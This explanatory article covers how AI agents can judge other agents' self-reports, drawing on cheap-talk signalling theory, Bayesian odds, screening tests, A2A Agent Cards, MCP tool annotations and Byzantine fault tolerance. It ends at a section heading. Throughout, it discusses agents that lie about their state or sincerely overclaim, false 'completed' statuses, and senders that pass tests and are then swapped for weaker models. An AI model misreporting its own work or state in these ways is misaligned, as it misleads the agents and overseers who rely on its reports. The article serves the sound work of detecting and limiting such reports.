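# Trusting Other AI Agents' Reports of Their Own State

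## What an agent's report about itself can tell another agent

Agents that work together often have to act on what other agents tell them about themselves. Aircraft broadcast their positions, servers in a cluster signal that they are still running, and AI agents report that they have finished a task. Each of these messages is a *self-report*, a claim by an agent about its own condition, past actions, capability or intention. The agent making the claim is the *sender*, and the agent deciding whether to act on it is the *receiver*. Economists, computer scientists and transport engineers have all studied how far a receiver should rely on self-reports when a mistake would do serious harm.

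Suppose agent B has been writing customer records to a database, and agent A has to migrate it by copying the contents to a new system and then switching all users over. If B writes a record after A has copied that part of the database, the record will be missing from the new system. B tells A, "I have stopped writing to the database", and A must decide whether to begin the migration.

### Four kinds of self-report

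B's message is a claim about its current state, which A can compare with records that B does not control, such as the database's list of open connections and its log of recent writes. Neither is conclusive, since a minute without writes could mean that B has stopped or that it is waiting for its next batch.

If B had instead reported a past action, such as "I copied the last 400 records to the archive", A could look for evidence of it. A could count the records in the archive or read a log, though a log that B writes is just another self-report.

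A claim of capability ("I can restore the database if the migration fails") is harder to check because there may be nothing to observe until the capability is needed. Agent A can ask agent B to restore a test copy, or look up how B did on similar jobs. Either way, A learns only how well B did in other cases and has to assume that the real case is similar.

When B states an intention, such as "I will not write again until you tell me to," A has no fact to check yet. A can consider what B would gain by breaking its word and how often B has kept it before. Economists call such a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds no one. A can also withdraw B's permission to write, which makes the promise unnecessary.

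These kinds overlap in practice. "I have stopped" describes the present, but A needs B to stay stopped until the migration ends, perhaps an hour later. A connection list can support only the claim that B is stopped now.

### Three ways a report can be false

B may be lying, or it may be faithfully reporting a belief that is wrong. For example, it may find its queue empty but overlook a background process that it started an hour ago and that is still writing. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) calls a fluent, well-formed but incorrect answer that carries no sign of doubt "confident-wrong", and treats it as the characteristic failure of agents built on language models.

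A report that was true when sent can also be out of date by the time it is read. Suppose agent B reports that it stopped at noon, a supervising program restarts it at 12:01, and agent A reads the message at 12:02. Kleppmann (2016) described a similar fault in software that uses locks to keep two programs from changing the same data. A program obtains a lock that expires after a set time, then pauses for a long time, for example while it clears unused memory. The lock expires during the pause, and when the program resumes, it writes as if it still held the lock. HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug. Claims of capability also go out of date, through what Mittal calls drift. A provider replaces the model behind an agent and the agent's reliability changes, but its advertisement stays the same.

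A receives the same sentence in each of these cases, but the remedies differ. The threat of a penalty may deter an agent from lying, but it doesn't help when an agent wrongly believes it has stopped. An expiry time on the message limits the damage from outdated reports but doesn't prevent lies.

### Why a signature does not settle the matter

Agents on a network can sign their messages cryptographically. According to the *digital signature* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, a properly implemented signature provides proof of origin, proof that nobody altered the data, and non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot later deny having signed. It does not prove that the message is true. B's signature on "I have stopped" is valid even if B is lying or mistaken. A can use a signed time stamp to check how old the claim is, but not whether it still holds.

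The same limit applies when a third party signs the claims. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a format for digital credentials in which an issuer signs claims about a subject, much as a university certifies a degree. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025) lists the format's core document as a finished standard. A draft of that document, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024), separates two steps. *Verification* establishes that a credential is authentic and current. In *validation*, the receiver decides by its own rules whether to rely on the claims, and the standard does not specify how.

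Authentication is still useful because it prevents an impostor from announcing in B's name that B has stopped. It also lets A attribute past statements to B, which A needs to do to build a record of B's honesty. But it doesn't establish whether B's current report is true. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security research on AI agents, found that systems commonly check an agent's identity once, grant it fixed permissions, and then treat those permissions as a proxy for trust, even though the agent's behaviour can change with every text it reads.

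### Where self-reports enter systems of AI agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a file editor or a database client. It can hand part of its task to a *subagent*, another agent that reports back when it is done. Anthropic explains in its developer documentation, *Subagents in the SDK*, that a subagent's intermediate tool calls and their results stay inside the subagent, and only its final message returns to the parent. This lets a subagent read dozens of files without filling the parent's limited working memory, but it also means the parent receives the subagent's self-report instead of a record of what it did.

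The program that runs both agents receives messages from inside the subagent, labeled with the parent's request, so a developer can compare the final message with what the subagent did. The parent also gets some facts directly from the surrounding software. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Code marks a subagent's output as partial when the subagent reaches its turn limit, regardless of how the subagent judges its own work.

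Errors accumulate when delegation goes several levels deep. Mittal gives the example of three agents in a chain, each right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), even though no agent reports a problem.

Agents built by different organisations need a common language. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how one agent, the client, delegates work to another. Google released it in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation has housed it since August 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the client cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan. Most of what the client does see is self-report. The other agent publishes an *Agent Card*, a file at a fixed web address that lists who it is, what it can do and how to reach it. Once work begins, the client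 follows the task through states such as "working", "completed" and "failed", which the agent doing the work announces itself. In the minimal server that Ghumare prints, the program calls the agent, forwards whatever comes back, and then emits "completed" without testing the result.

Agent Cards can carry signatures. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare explains that a valid signature protects the card's integrity, but the client must decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. The card describes skills by names, tags and examples. Mittal observes that it has no field for how often the agent succeeds, what evidence supports a claimed skill, or when somebody should check it again. A careful agent and an overconfident one can therefore publish the same card.

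The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers communication between an agent and the tools it uses. A server that offers tools can annotate them, for example as read-only or destructive. In a post for the Model Context Protocol (2026), its maintainers stress that these annotations are hints, and that a client must treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the server. A tool labeled read-only could still delete files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust.

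How much a client needs to trust a tool's label depends partly on what it does with the label. A "read-only" label lets the client skip asking the user for confirmation, so the client needs it to be true. A "destructive" label only makes the client more careful, so little is lost if it is wrong. For the same reason, when a server provides no annotations, the client should assume by default that the tool changes things and may destroy them. For guarantees, the maintainers point to sandboxes and network controls.

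Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, sort the possible grounds for trust between agents into six kinds. In the database case, A might rely on B's own description of itself (Claim), a credential from an endorser (Brief), cryptographic evidence of what B's software did (Proof), a deposit that B forfeits if it misbehaves (Stake), ratings from earlier partners (Reputation), or limits that prevent B from writing (Constraint). They class Agent Cards as Claims and note that signing a card does not verify what it says. They conclude that none of the six is enough alone and that the requirements should rise with the risk, from self-description for harmless look-ups to several mechanisms at once where lives depend on the outcome. They compare designs and do not measure how well each works, but their argument fits the database case well. Constraint differs from the other five because A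 does not have to decide whether to believe B.

### Weighing a report

Often A cannot constrain B and has to judge. The rule for doing so is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express what A believed before the message arrived. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose A, knowing B's schedule, puts the probability that B has stopped at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and that B says "stopped" 98% of the time when it has stopped.

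The probability that B has stopped now depends on how often B says "stopped" while it is still writing. If that happens 50% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.50, or 1.96. The posterior odds are 9 × 1.96 = 17.64 to 1, a probability of about 0.946. If it happens only 2% of the time, the ratio is 49, the odds are 441 to 1, and the probability is about 0.998. These rates include lies, mistakes and stale reports, so A can use the rule without knowing why B's report might be false.

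Whether 0.946 is high enough for A to start depends on the possible losses. Suppose a wrong start loses data worth 1,000 units, waiting loses 10 units, and a correct start loses nothing. If *p* is the probability that B has stopped, the expected loss from starting is (1 − *p*) × 1,000, which is less than 10 only when *p* exceeds 0.99. When the first sender reports that B has stopped, the expected loss from starting is about 54, so A should wait. When the second sender reports it in the same words, the expected loss is a little over 2, so A should start.

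Shi and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI agents. They divide the system's trust by the riskiness of the action and allow the action only if the ratio clears a threshold. In a middle band, the system asks a human. A rule based on expected losses doesn't need a separately chosen threshold, but the middle band is a useful addition because A can also do more than start or wait.

For example, A can look at the database's connection list. Suppose the list looks clear in 99% of cases when B has stopped and in 10% when it has not, a likelihood ratio of 9.9. A clear list alone raises A's probability that B has stopped to about 0.989, just short of the threshold. Adding the unreliable sender's report raises it to about 0.994, so A can start. A weak report can therefore still help, provided that the check does not fail for the same reason as the report.

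That proviso is easy to violate. If A asks the unreliable sender four times and multiplies its odds by 1.96 for each reply, it reaches about 133 to 1 and starts the migration. But if B has overlooked a background process, it will overlook it all four times, so the last three replies add almost no information. Asking four agents that run on the same model may be little better.

The result also depends on the prior and on how old the report is. If A had started at 0.5, even the reliable sender's report would have raised that only to 0.98, and A should wait. If B has a 0.5% chance of being restarted each minute, the 0.998 falls below 0.99 in under two minutes.

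The rate of false reports is the hardest number to obtain. To reach the threshold from a prior of 0.9, A needs a likelihood ratio above 11, so B must say "stopped" in fewer than about 8.9% of the cases in which it is still writing. If B has stopped nine times out of ten, a hundred past exchanges contain only about ten such cases, and correct reports in all ten are compatible with a false-report rate of 25%. To be 95% confident that the rate is low enough, A would need about 33 such cases without a false report, or some 330 exchanges in all. Few receivers will have that much history with one sender, and fewer still with a sender whose model has just changed.

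### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about false-report rates comes from several kinds of sources. Theory can show when an agent would not benefit from lying, how many arbitrarily misbehaving components (Byzantine faults) a system can tolerate, and how fast a record of past conduct becomes informative, but only under assumptions that real agents may not meet. In simulations of vehicle networks, researchers insert the false messages themselves, so they can count how many a detector misses, at least for the attacks they thought of. The history of aircraft, ships and servers includes real failures with real consequences, but not the false reports that nobody noticed. Experiments on language-model agents compare an agent's account with a log of what it did, which gives actual rates for particular models and tasks, though these become outdated as the models change. Observation of agents in use is closer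 to the conditions a receiver will face, but it depends on what operators record and publish. Tests of protocols that attach evidence to the claim itself can measure how many false claims the evidence exposes and what resources are needed to produce it, for the kinds of falsehood the designers chose to test.

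## What signalling theory says about believing a claim

To weigh B's report, A needs some idea of how often B would send the same report if it were false. Signalling theory, a branch of game theory, approaches this through incentives. It assumes that the sender knows the truth and picks whatever message will get the response it wants. The receiver knows what the sender wants and interprets the message accordingly. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each side, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

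### When words alone carry information

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that a receiver can sometimes learn from cheap talk, meaning claims that carry no direct penalty for lying. In its example, a company called Rayco has to give Sally either a demanding job or an easy one, and only Sally knows her ability. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, a mistake by Rayco would hurt her too, so she has no reason to lie and Rayco can simply ask her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case and Rayco will learn nothing.

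Most senders have interests that partly match the receiver's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models such a sender. In the simplest version, B might have a job that needs a share *t* of a server, where *t* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. B knows *t*, but A has to allocate a share *y* without knowing *t*. A wants to allocate exactly what the job needs, so its loss is (*y* − *t*)². B wants an extra margin *b*, so its loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)². A knows *b*.

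B cannot credibly report an exact figure. If A took the figure at face value, B would report *t* + *b* and get its ideal share. If A subtracted a fixed amount from every report, B would raise its report by the same amount.

A vaguer claim can still work. Let B say only whether *t* is below or above a threshold *s*. A then does best to allocate the middle of the range, which is *s*/2 or (1 + *s*)/2. For B to tell the truth on both sides of the threshold, it must be indifferent between these two allocations when its need is exactly *s*. Its ideal share is then *s* + *b*, which has to lie halfway between them:

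*s* + *b* = (1 + 2*s*)/4, so *s* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the threshold is 0.3. A allocates 0.15 when B says "below 0.3" and 0.65 when B says "above 0.3". If B needs 0.2, it would like to get 0.3. B tells the truth because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. It would exaggerate slightly if it could, but the only lie available would get it much more than it wants.

With a smaller bias, B can divide the range more finely. Each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, and the lengths must add up to 1, so *N* intervals are possible only if

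2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals. A bias of 0.1 allows only two, since three would make the left side 1.2. If the bias is 0.25 or more, even two are impossible, and nothing B says about its needs is credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form for a wider class of preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

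With *b* = 0.1, even two intervals cut A's expected loss from about 0.083, when A knows nothing, to about 0.031. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that B's expected loss is A's plus *b*², so B gains as well, and both sides prefer more informative reports. If B could commit to exact honesty, its loss would fall from about 0.041 to 0.01. A sender with a moderate bias therefore has its own reason to welcome a check on its reports.

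The model also has an equilibrium in which A ignores B, so B says nothing useful. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome implausible for people who share a language, because listeners usually start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

Many self-reports between agents are coarser than a share of a server, such as whether a task is done. Wolitzky considers a quantity that can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, a sender whose true value is 0 gains by claiming 1/4, so full honesty fails. By the same arithmetic, full honesty works if the bias is at most 1/8, half the gap between neighbouring values, because the smallest possible lie then overshoots the sender's preferred value by at least as much as the truth falls short of it.

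Comparisons can be credible even when a sender's general claims are not. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who profits equally from selling either. Buyers can't rely on the seller's praise for both goods, but the seller has no reason to lie about which one is better. When the goods' values are drawn at random, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an agent that wants work of any kind could credibly say that it is better at translation than at accounting. But if accounting pays even slightly more, the agent may say it is better at accounting whether or not that is true.

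*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight language models in the sender's position and logged 39,569 calls. The models revealed far more than the equilibrium allows. At a bias of 0.12, messages from the seven models that kept to the required format carried about 82% of the possible information on the study's measure, compared with 18% in the most informative equilibrium. A model typically stated the true value plus its bias, so a receiver could recover the true value by subtracting the bias. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. However, the study scored the messages against a statistical receiver that had learned how each model reports, and with such a receiver, vague messages would have given the models a lower payoff than open ones did. The result therefore doesn't show how the models would behave if vagueness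 gave them a higher payoff. It does suggest that the interval formula can underestimate how much a receiver can learn from current models, provided that the receiver knows the bias or has enough past reports to estimate it.

### Promises and plans

A claim about what the sender will do differs from a claim about a server's load because the sender can still change what it does. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests. A message is *self-committing* if the sender would want to carry it out once the receiver believes it. It is *self-signalling* if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when it is true and not otherwise.

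Two delivery robots meet at a doorway that only one can pass through at a time. Neither minds which goes first, but they lose time if both wait or both enter. One announces, "I will yield." If the other believes this, it will enter, so the first robot does best to wait as promised. A robot that meant to enter would not send this message, because the other would enter too. For both reasons, the other robot can rely on the message.

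A promise to wait still passes the test if both robots would rather go first, since breaking it would still block the doorway. Announcing "I am going first" is less useful here, because both robots may say it, which leaves the order unsettled.

The promise "I will yield" is much less credible between two programs that share an overloaded network link. Each can yield by sending slowly, or it can send at full speed. With Farrell and Rabin's payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma, each program gets 7 if both yield and 6 if neither does. If only one yields, it gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each program therefore does better by sending at full speed, whatever the other does. It has no reason to keep its promise, but it has an incentive to be believed whether or not the promise is true. Unless the two programs expect to deal with each other again, the receiver should give the promise no weight.

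The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out a case where the two tests disagree. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, choose separately between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching rabbits, which either can do alone. The first number in each cell is Artemis's payoff.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

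If Artemis says "I will hunt stag" and Calliope believes her, Artemis does best to keep her word, so the message is self-committing. But it isn't self-signalling, because Artemis would want Calliope to believe it even if she planned to catch rabbits. Catching rabbits gets Artemis 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if she doesn't. Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from the message. Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talking would help anyway. It would have to make Calliope very confident, since hunting stag is her better choice only if she is more than 7/8 sure that Artemis will do the same.

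In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998), one student in each pair sent a written message and then chose a move. The three versions of the game required between 2/3 and 7/8 confidence that the other player would cooperate. Players who announced the cooperative move made it 94% of the time, so it made sense to believe them. Without messages, only 35% of moves were cooperative. In a prisoner's dilemma played by students, however, senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, and 90% of all moves were defections.

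Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had both players announce their plans at the same time. In Aumann's kind of game, players who announced the cooperative move made it only 45% of the time. In a nearly identical game, where a player who meant to play safe gained nothing by misleading the other, they did so 87% of the time. This supports Aumann, since players kept their word much more often when the payoffs gave them no motive to mislead.

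The order of decisions also matters. When Charness made senders fix their move before writing the message, and receivers knew this, cooperative play followed a cooperative message only 52% of the time. That was too low for receivers to profit from trusting the message in any version of the game. Software agents often settle on a plan before announcing it, which is closer to this arrangement. These rates come from students playing for small sums, so they can't be applied to AI agents, but they show that a receiver should ask whether the sender's promise can still affect what the sender does.

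### Signals that cost something

An action that is harder for dishonest senders may distinguish them from honest ones when words can't. The economist Michael Spence described education this way in 1973. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, and asking doesn't help because, as the professor says in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, everyone will claim to be a good employee. A degree can be informative if it is harder for less able students to earn.

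Let *g* be the sender's gain when the receiver believes its claim. A signal separates true claims from false ones if it costs less than *g* to a sender whose claim is true and more than *g* to one whose claim is false. If a contract to migrate a database is worth 10 to B, and a demonstration costs a capable agent 3 and an incapable one 12, only capable agents will give the demonstration. If the incapable agent's cost drops to 8, both will give it and A learns nothing. If instead the capable agent's cost rises to 11, neither will. A also learns nothing about ability from a registration fee that is the same for everyone, however high it is.

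A costly message need not completely separate hostile senders from the rest. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) analyses a version of the stag hunt in which some players are hostile, meaning they always choose conflict, and a player can pay to send a reassuring message. If the message is too cheap, hostile players send it too, and if it is too expensive, nobody does. For costs in between, there is an equilibrium in which just enough hostile players pay to make the receiver indifferent between trusting the message and not. A receiver that treats the message as proof will therefore sometimes trust a hostile player.

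Biologists have used the same idea to explain honest signals between animals. Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because it is a handicap, and Alan Grafen later formalized the argument mathematically. Other theorists objected that honest signals need not be costly in equilibrium. Spence's condition supports their objection, because it sets a minimum cost for a false signal but allows a true one to cost nothing. For example, a deposit that B gets back if its claim proves true costs an honest and accurate sender almost nothing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model, which covers the cases between free lies and evidence that nobody can fake.

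### Tests set by the receiver

Instead of waiting for a signal, a receiver can test the sender, which economists call *screening*. Suppose A gives a new sender ten tasks whose answers A already knows. A sender that is right 95% of the time passes all ten with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, while one that is right 60% of the time does so with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. The likelihood ratio is about 99, so if A thought the two types equally likely beforehand, a perfect score makes it 99% sure that the sender is the more accurate type.

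The test also rejects four in ten good senders. If A accepts nine or more correct answers, about 91% of good senders pass, but so do 4.6% of poor ones, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 20. The better rule depends on how many candidates A has and how much damage a poor one could do.

Several things can ruin these figures:

- **Leaked answers.** If one poor sender in ten has seen the tasks, more than 10% of poor senders will pass, and the ratio for a perfect score drops below 6.
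- **A change of model.** The test measures the model that answered it. A provider may replace that model the next day, or use an expensive one for tests and a cheap one for ordinary work. A can retest after every announced change and hide test tasks among real ones, but the provider may not announce the change.
- **Unrepresentative tasks.** The calculation treats the ten results as independent and typical of the real work. A sender that handles every short document correctly and fails on every long one will score ten out of ten if all the test documents are short.

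Tests are also much better at exposing poor senders than at certifying excellent ones. To get the same likelihood ratio of 99 between a sender that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time, A would need about 112 correct answers in a row, and even the better sender would manage that only a third of the time. In the migration example, A needed to be more than 99% sure. Ten correct answers may convince A that a sender is right 95% of the time, but such a sender is still wrong one time in twenty. Where mistakes are dangerous, passing a short test therefore doesn't justify relying on a sender's word alone.

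### Advertised skill as a market for lemons

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons" (bad used cars) describes one thing that can happen when receivers neither test senders nor ask for costly signals. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, so the average falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

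Mittal applies this to agents that advertise their skills. In a simple case, a reliable agent costs 8 to run and is worth 10 to a client, while an unreliable one costs 3 and is worth 4. If the two kinds are equally common and their advertisements look the same, clients will pay 7. The reliable agents can't cover their costs, so they leave, and the price falls to 4. Mittal shows that the market can also decay without anyone leaving. A provider that pays to improve its agent looks no different from one that doesn't, so no provider has a reason to pay.

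The proposed solution is to meet Spence's condition. If proving a true claim costs nothing, sustaining an overclaim must cost more than it gains. If a reliable provider bears some cost to prove its claim, that cost must also be less than the gain. Mittal suggests making overclaiming more costly through tests, independent evaluations and a lasting record of results.

This analysis includes no measurements of any real market. In Mittal's simulation, the share of reliable providers collapses without tests and recovers once overclaiming costs providers more than they gain from it. But no language model takes part, and Mittal chose every agent's reliability in advance, so the simulation can only confirm that the equations behave as derived. The collapse also depends on the model's assumptions. The model predicts that good providers will stay if the average price is still higher than what they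 could earn elsewhere. Providers that use their own agents also have a reason to improve them, even if clients can't see the improvement.

Reliability matters more when agents delegate to other agents. Mittal's figure of 61% for a chain of three agents that are each 85% reliable assumes that their errors are independent. Otherwise, the chain's reliability can range from 55%, if no two agents ever fail on the same job, to 85%, if they all fail on the same jobs. If A can catch and correct half the errors at each step, each agent's effective reliability rises to 92.5% and the chain's to about 79%.

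### Senders that are wrong about themselves

All these models assume that the sender knows the truth about itself. In Mittal's proofs, each provider observes whether its agent is reliable. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Mittal describes the typical overclaim as a faithful report of a mistaken belief, which conflicts with that assumption. Whether the sender knows the truth affects which remedies work.

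Suppose a job pays 10 and requires a deposit, which B forfeits if its work is wrong. With a deposit of 50, an agent that is right 95% of the time expects to lose 2.5 and accepts. An agent that is right 60% of the time expects to lose 20 and declines, provided it knows its own error rate. If it wrongly believes it is right 95% of the time, it also expects to lose 2.5 and accepts. A larger deposit doesn't separate the overconfident agent from the reliable one, because both make the same calculation and both decline once the deposit exceeds 200.

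The overconfident agent loses 10 per job on average, which may eventually drive it out, but by then its clients will have received many wrong answers. The company behind the agent may have measured its error rate, in which case the deposit can deter the company even though the agent is sincere. Experiments are needed to find out how often language-model agents overestimate themselves.

Shared interests don't guarantee an accurate report either. A subagent that gains nothing by misleading its parent will report sincerely, as Sally does when she only wants the right job, but if it has misjudged its own work, the parent will still be misled. A test with known answers avoids this problem because the score doesn't depend on the sender's opinion of itself. An agent that is right 60% of the time has a 0.6% chance of getting ten out of ten, however confident it is.

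## What Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees and what it assumes

When several agents act on the same report, a faulty sender can do damage by telling them different things. Suppose A and C are waiting for B to report that it has stopped writing to the old database. A will then copy the records to the new database, and C will redirect users there. If only C goes ahead, users find an empty database. If only A does, users keep changing the old records and the copy goes out of date.

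Computer scientists call a fault *Byzantine* if the faulty component may do anything at all, including sending contradictory messages to its peers. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked out how many components a system needs to reach agreement despite such faults. The name comes from their later paper, *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which a commander sends an order to several lieutenants and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

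- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

In the database example, B is the commander, A and C are the lieutenants, and a loyal agent is one that follows the protocol.

### Why three agents cannot cope with one fault

A and C can try to protect themselves by telling each other what B said. The table shows two cases where one of the three agents is faulty.

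| Faulty agent | B tells A | B tells C | C tells A |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | "Stopped" | "Stopped" | "B told me it is still writing" |
| B | "Stopped" | "Still writing" | "B told me it is still writing" |

If C is the faulty agent, B is loyal, so A has to act on "stopped". But A receives the same messages when B is faulty, so it will act on "stopped" then too. Similarly, if B had honestly told both A and C "still writing" and A had misreported it, C would have to act on "still writing". C can't rule this out when B is faulty, so it acts on "still writing" while A acts on "stopped". As a result, A copies the records but C doesn't redirect the users.

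Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because equally plausible ones have led to false results. The 1980 paper gives a rigorous proof, which also shows that more rounds of messages don't help.

More generally, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 agents to tolerate *f* faulty ones. For example, suppose six agents could tolerate two faulty ones among them. Then three agents could each simulate two of the six, and a single fault among the three would affect only two simulated agents. The three could therefore tolerate one fault, which is impossible.

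Four agents are enough to tolerate one fault. With a third receiver, D, each receiver tells the other two what B said, then takes the majority of the three versions it has. If D is faulty, A still has "stopped" from both B and C. If B is faulty, the three receivers are all loyal and relay its messages accurately, so they have the same three versions and make the same choice. They also need a default, such as waiting, in case there is no majority.

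This takes nine messages. With seven agents and two possible faults, the original method needs three rounds and 156 messages, because the agents must also report what others told them B said.

### What signatures change

Signatures prevent agents from misquoting each other. If B signs "stopped" for A and "still writing" for C, A and C can exchange the signed messages, see that B has contradicted itself and fall back on the default. If B signs only "stopped", C can't forge a "still writing" message from B. Lamport and colleagues prove that with unforgeable signatures, loyal agents can reach agreement no matter how many others are faulty. The loyal agents still need enough rounds of messages and a way to tell when an expected message is missing.

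A faulty agent can still refuse to pass on a message. It can also lie about itself, as Pease and colleagues state, and the signatures will then help all the receivers agree on the false report.

### How a practical protocol works

On the internet, a missing message may just be late. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents PBFT, a protocol designed for this setting. It keeps copies of a service on several servers and makes them process the same requests in the same order.

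Suppose that four servers each hold a copy of a status board for agents, and that at most one server is faulty, so *f* = 1. When B wants to post "stopped", the protocol works roughly as follows:

1. B sends the request to the server currently in charge, the *primary*. The primary gives the request a sequence number and forwards it to the other three servers, the *backups*.
2. Each backup that accepts the request tells all the other servers which request it has for that number. A server moves on when it has the primary's message and matching messages from two backups (2*f*), which may include itself.
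3. The server announces that it is ready to commit. Once it has three matching announcements (2*f* + 1), including its own, it carries out the request in the agreed order.
4. Each server replies to B, which accepts a result when two replies (*f* + 1) match, since at least one of them must come from a working server.

The groups of three in steps 2 and 3 are called *quorums*. With four servers, any two quorums share at least two servers. At most one server is faulty, so at least one working server belongs to both quorums. A working server never endorses two different requests for the same number, so two conflicting requests can't both get a quorum.

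PBFT needs 3*f* + 1 servers to tolerate *f* faulty ones, even though it uses signatures. With *n* servers, a client can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because the *f* faulty servers may never answer. But the silent servers may just be slow, in which case *f* of the replies received could be from faulty ones. The remaining *n* − 2*f* replies must outnumber the faulty ones, so *n* has to be greater than 3*f*. In a test, a shared file system using PBFT was only 3% slower than a standard one without copies.

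PBFT guarantees safety and liveness under different conditions. *Safety* means the working servers never give conflicting accounts of what happened. It holds however long messages take, provided no more than *f* servers are faulty. *Liveness* means clients eventually get an answer. It also requires that message delays don't grow without limit. If the primary seems to have failed, the other servers replace it, but they can't be sure it isn't just slow.

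If two of the four servers crash, the other two can't form a quorum of three. The board stops accepting updates, but its existing entries remain consistent. If the two servers send false messages instead, safety can fail too. A wrong start is far worse for A than waiting, so A prefers a system that stops when it can't reach agreement. A vehicle that has to brake or steer can't always wait, so it also needs a safe action to take when no answer arrives.

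### Agreement on a report does not make it true

These protocols make loyal agents agree on what B said, but they don't test whether B has stopped. In the 1980 paper, each component starts with a *private value*, such as its clock time or a sensor reading, and the other components have to learn the value it sends. If B mistakenly reports that it has stopped, the protocol will correctly deliver that false report to everyone.

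Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and a solution to the generals problem only guarantees that all processors use the same value. For important inputs, they recommend several separate devices, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty client can write garbage into a shared file, which PBFT then copies. They propose limiting the damage with access controls, which corresponds to A withdrawing B's permission to write.

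Sending B's message to more agents therefore doesn't make it more credible, though having more agents observe the reported fact directly can. Several agents can check the database's connection list or count the records in an archive, and others may have seen B restore a database before. None of them can observe whether B intends to start writing again. If seven agents vote that B will keep its promise, and the promise is their only evidence, the vote gives A no information beyond what B already told it.

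Votes on answers have the same problem. Jo and Park (2025) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* that when language-model agents vote on one agent's proposal, a majority can approve a poor answer even though a better one was available.

### Agreeing on a number

Agents that measure the same quantity will rarely get identical results. Allowing approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of agents needed. Lamport and colleagues show that getting the generals to attack within ten minutes of each other also takes 3*f* + 1 generals. But approximate agreement does allow a simpler method, which Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985) analysed in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Each agent collects all the values, discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest, and averages values from the rest.

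Suppose five robots measure the distance to the same wall and report 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.2 and 50 metres. The ordinary average is about 14 metres. If at most one robot is faulty, each robot can discard the lowest and highest values and average the other three, which gives about 5.03 metres.

Discarding 4.8 wastes an honest reading, but the robots don't know in advance whether the faulty value will be too high or too low. If a faulty value survives, at least one honest value is as high or higher and at least one is as low or lower, so the average always stays within the range of the honest readings. In this example, the faulty robot can only move the result between 4.90 and 5.03 metres, whatever it reports.

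The faulty robot can send different values to different robots, so after one round the honest robots' averages may differ by up to 0.13 metres. The honest robots then repeat the procedure with their new averages. With five robots and one fault, each round reduces the largest possible difference to a third, so after four rounds the honest robots are within 5 millimetres of each other. This assumes that messages arrive within a known time. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, the method needs more than 5*f* robots to tolerate *f* faults, or at least six for one fault.

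The method does not protect against a second faulty robot if the others allow for only one. With reports of 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 50 and 50, one of the 50s remains and the average is about 20 metres. A result within the range of the honest reports can also be inaccurate. If a glass wall makes all five sensors read too far, the robots will agree on a distance that is too long.

### Why the network matters

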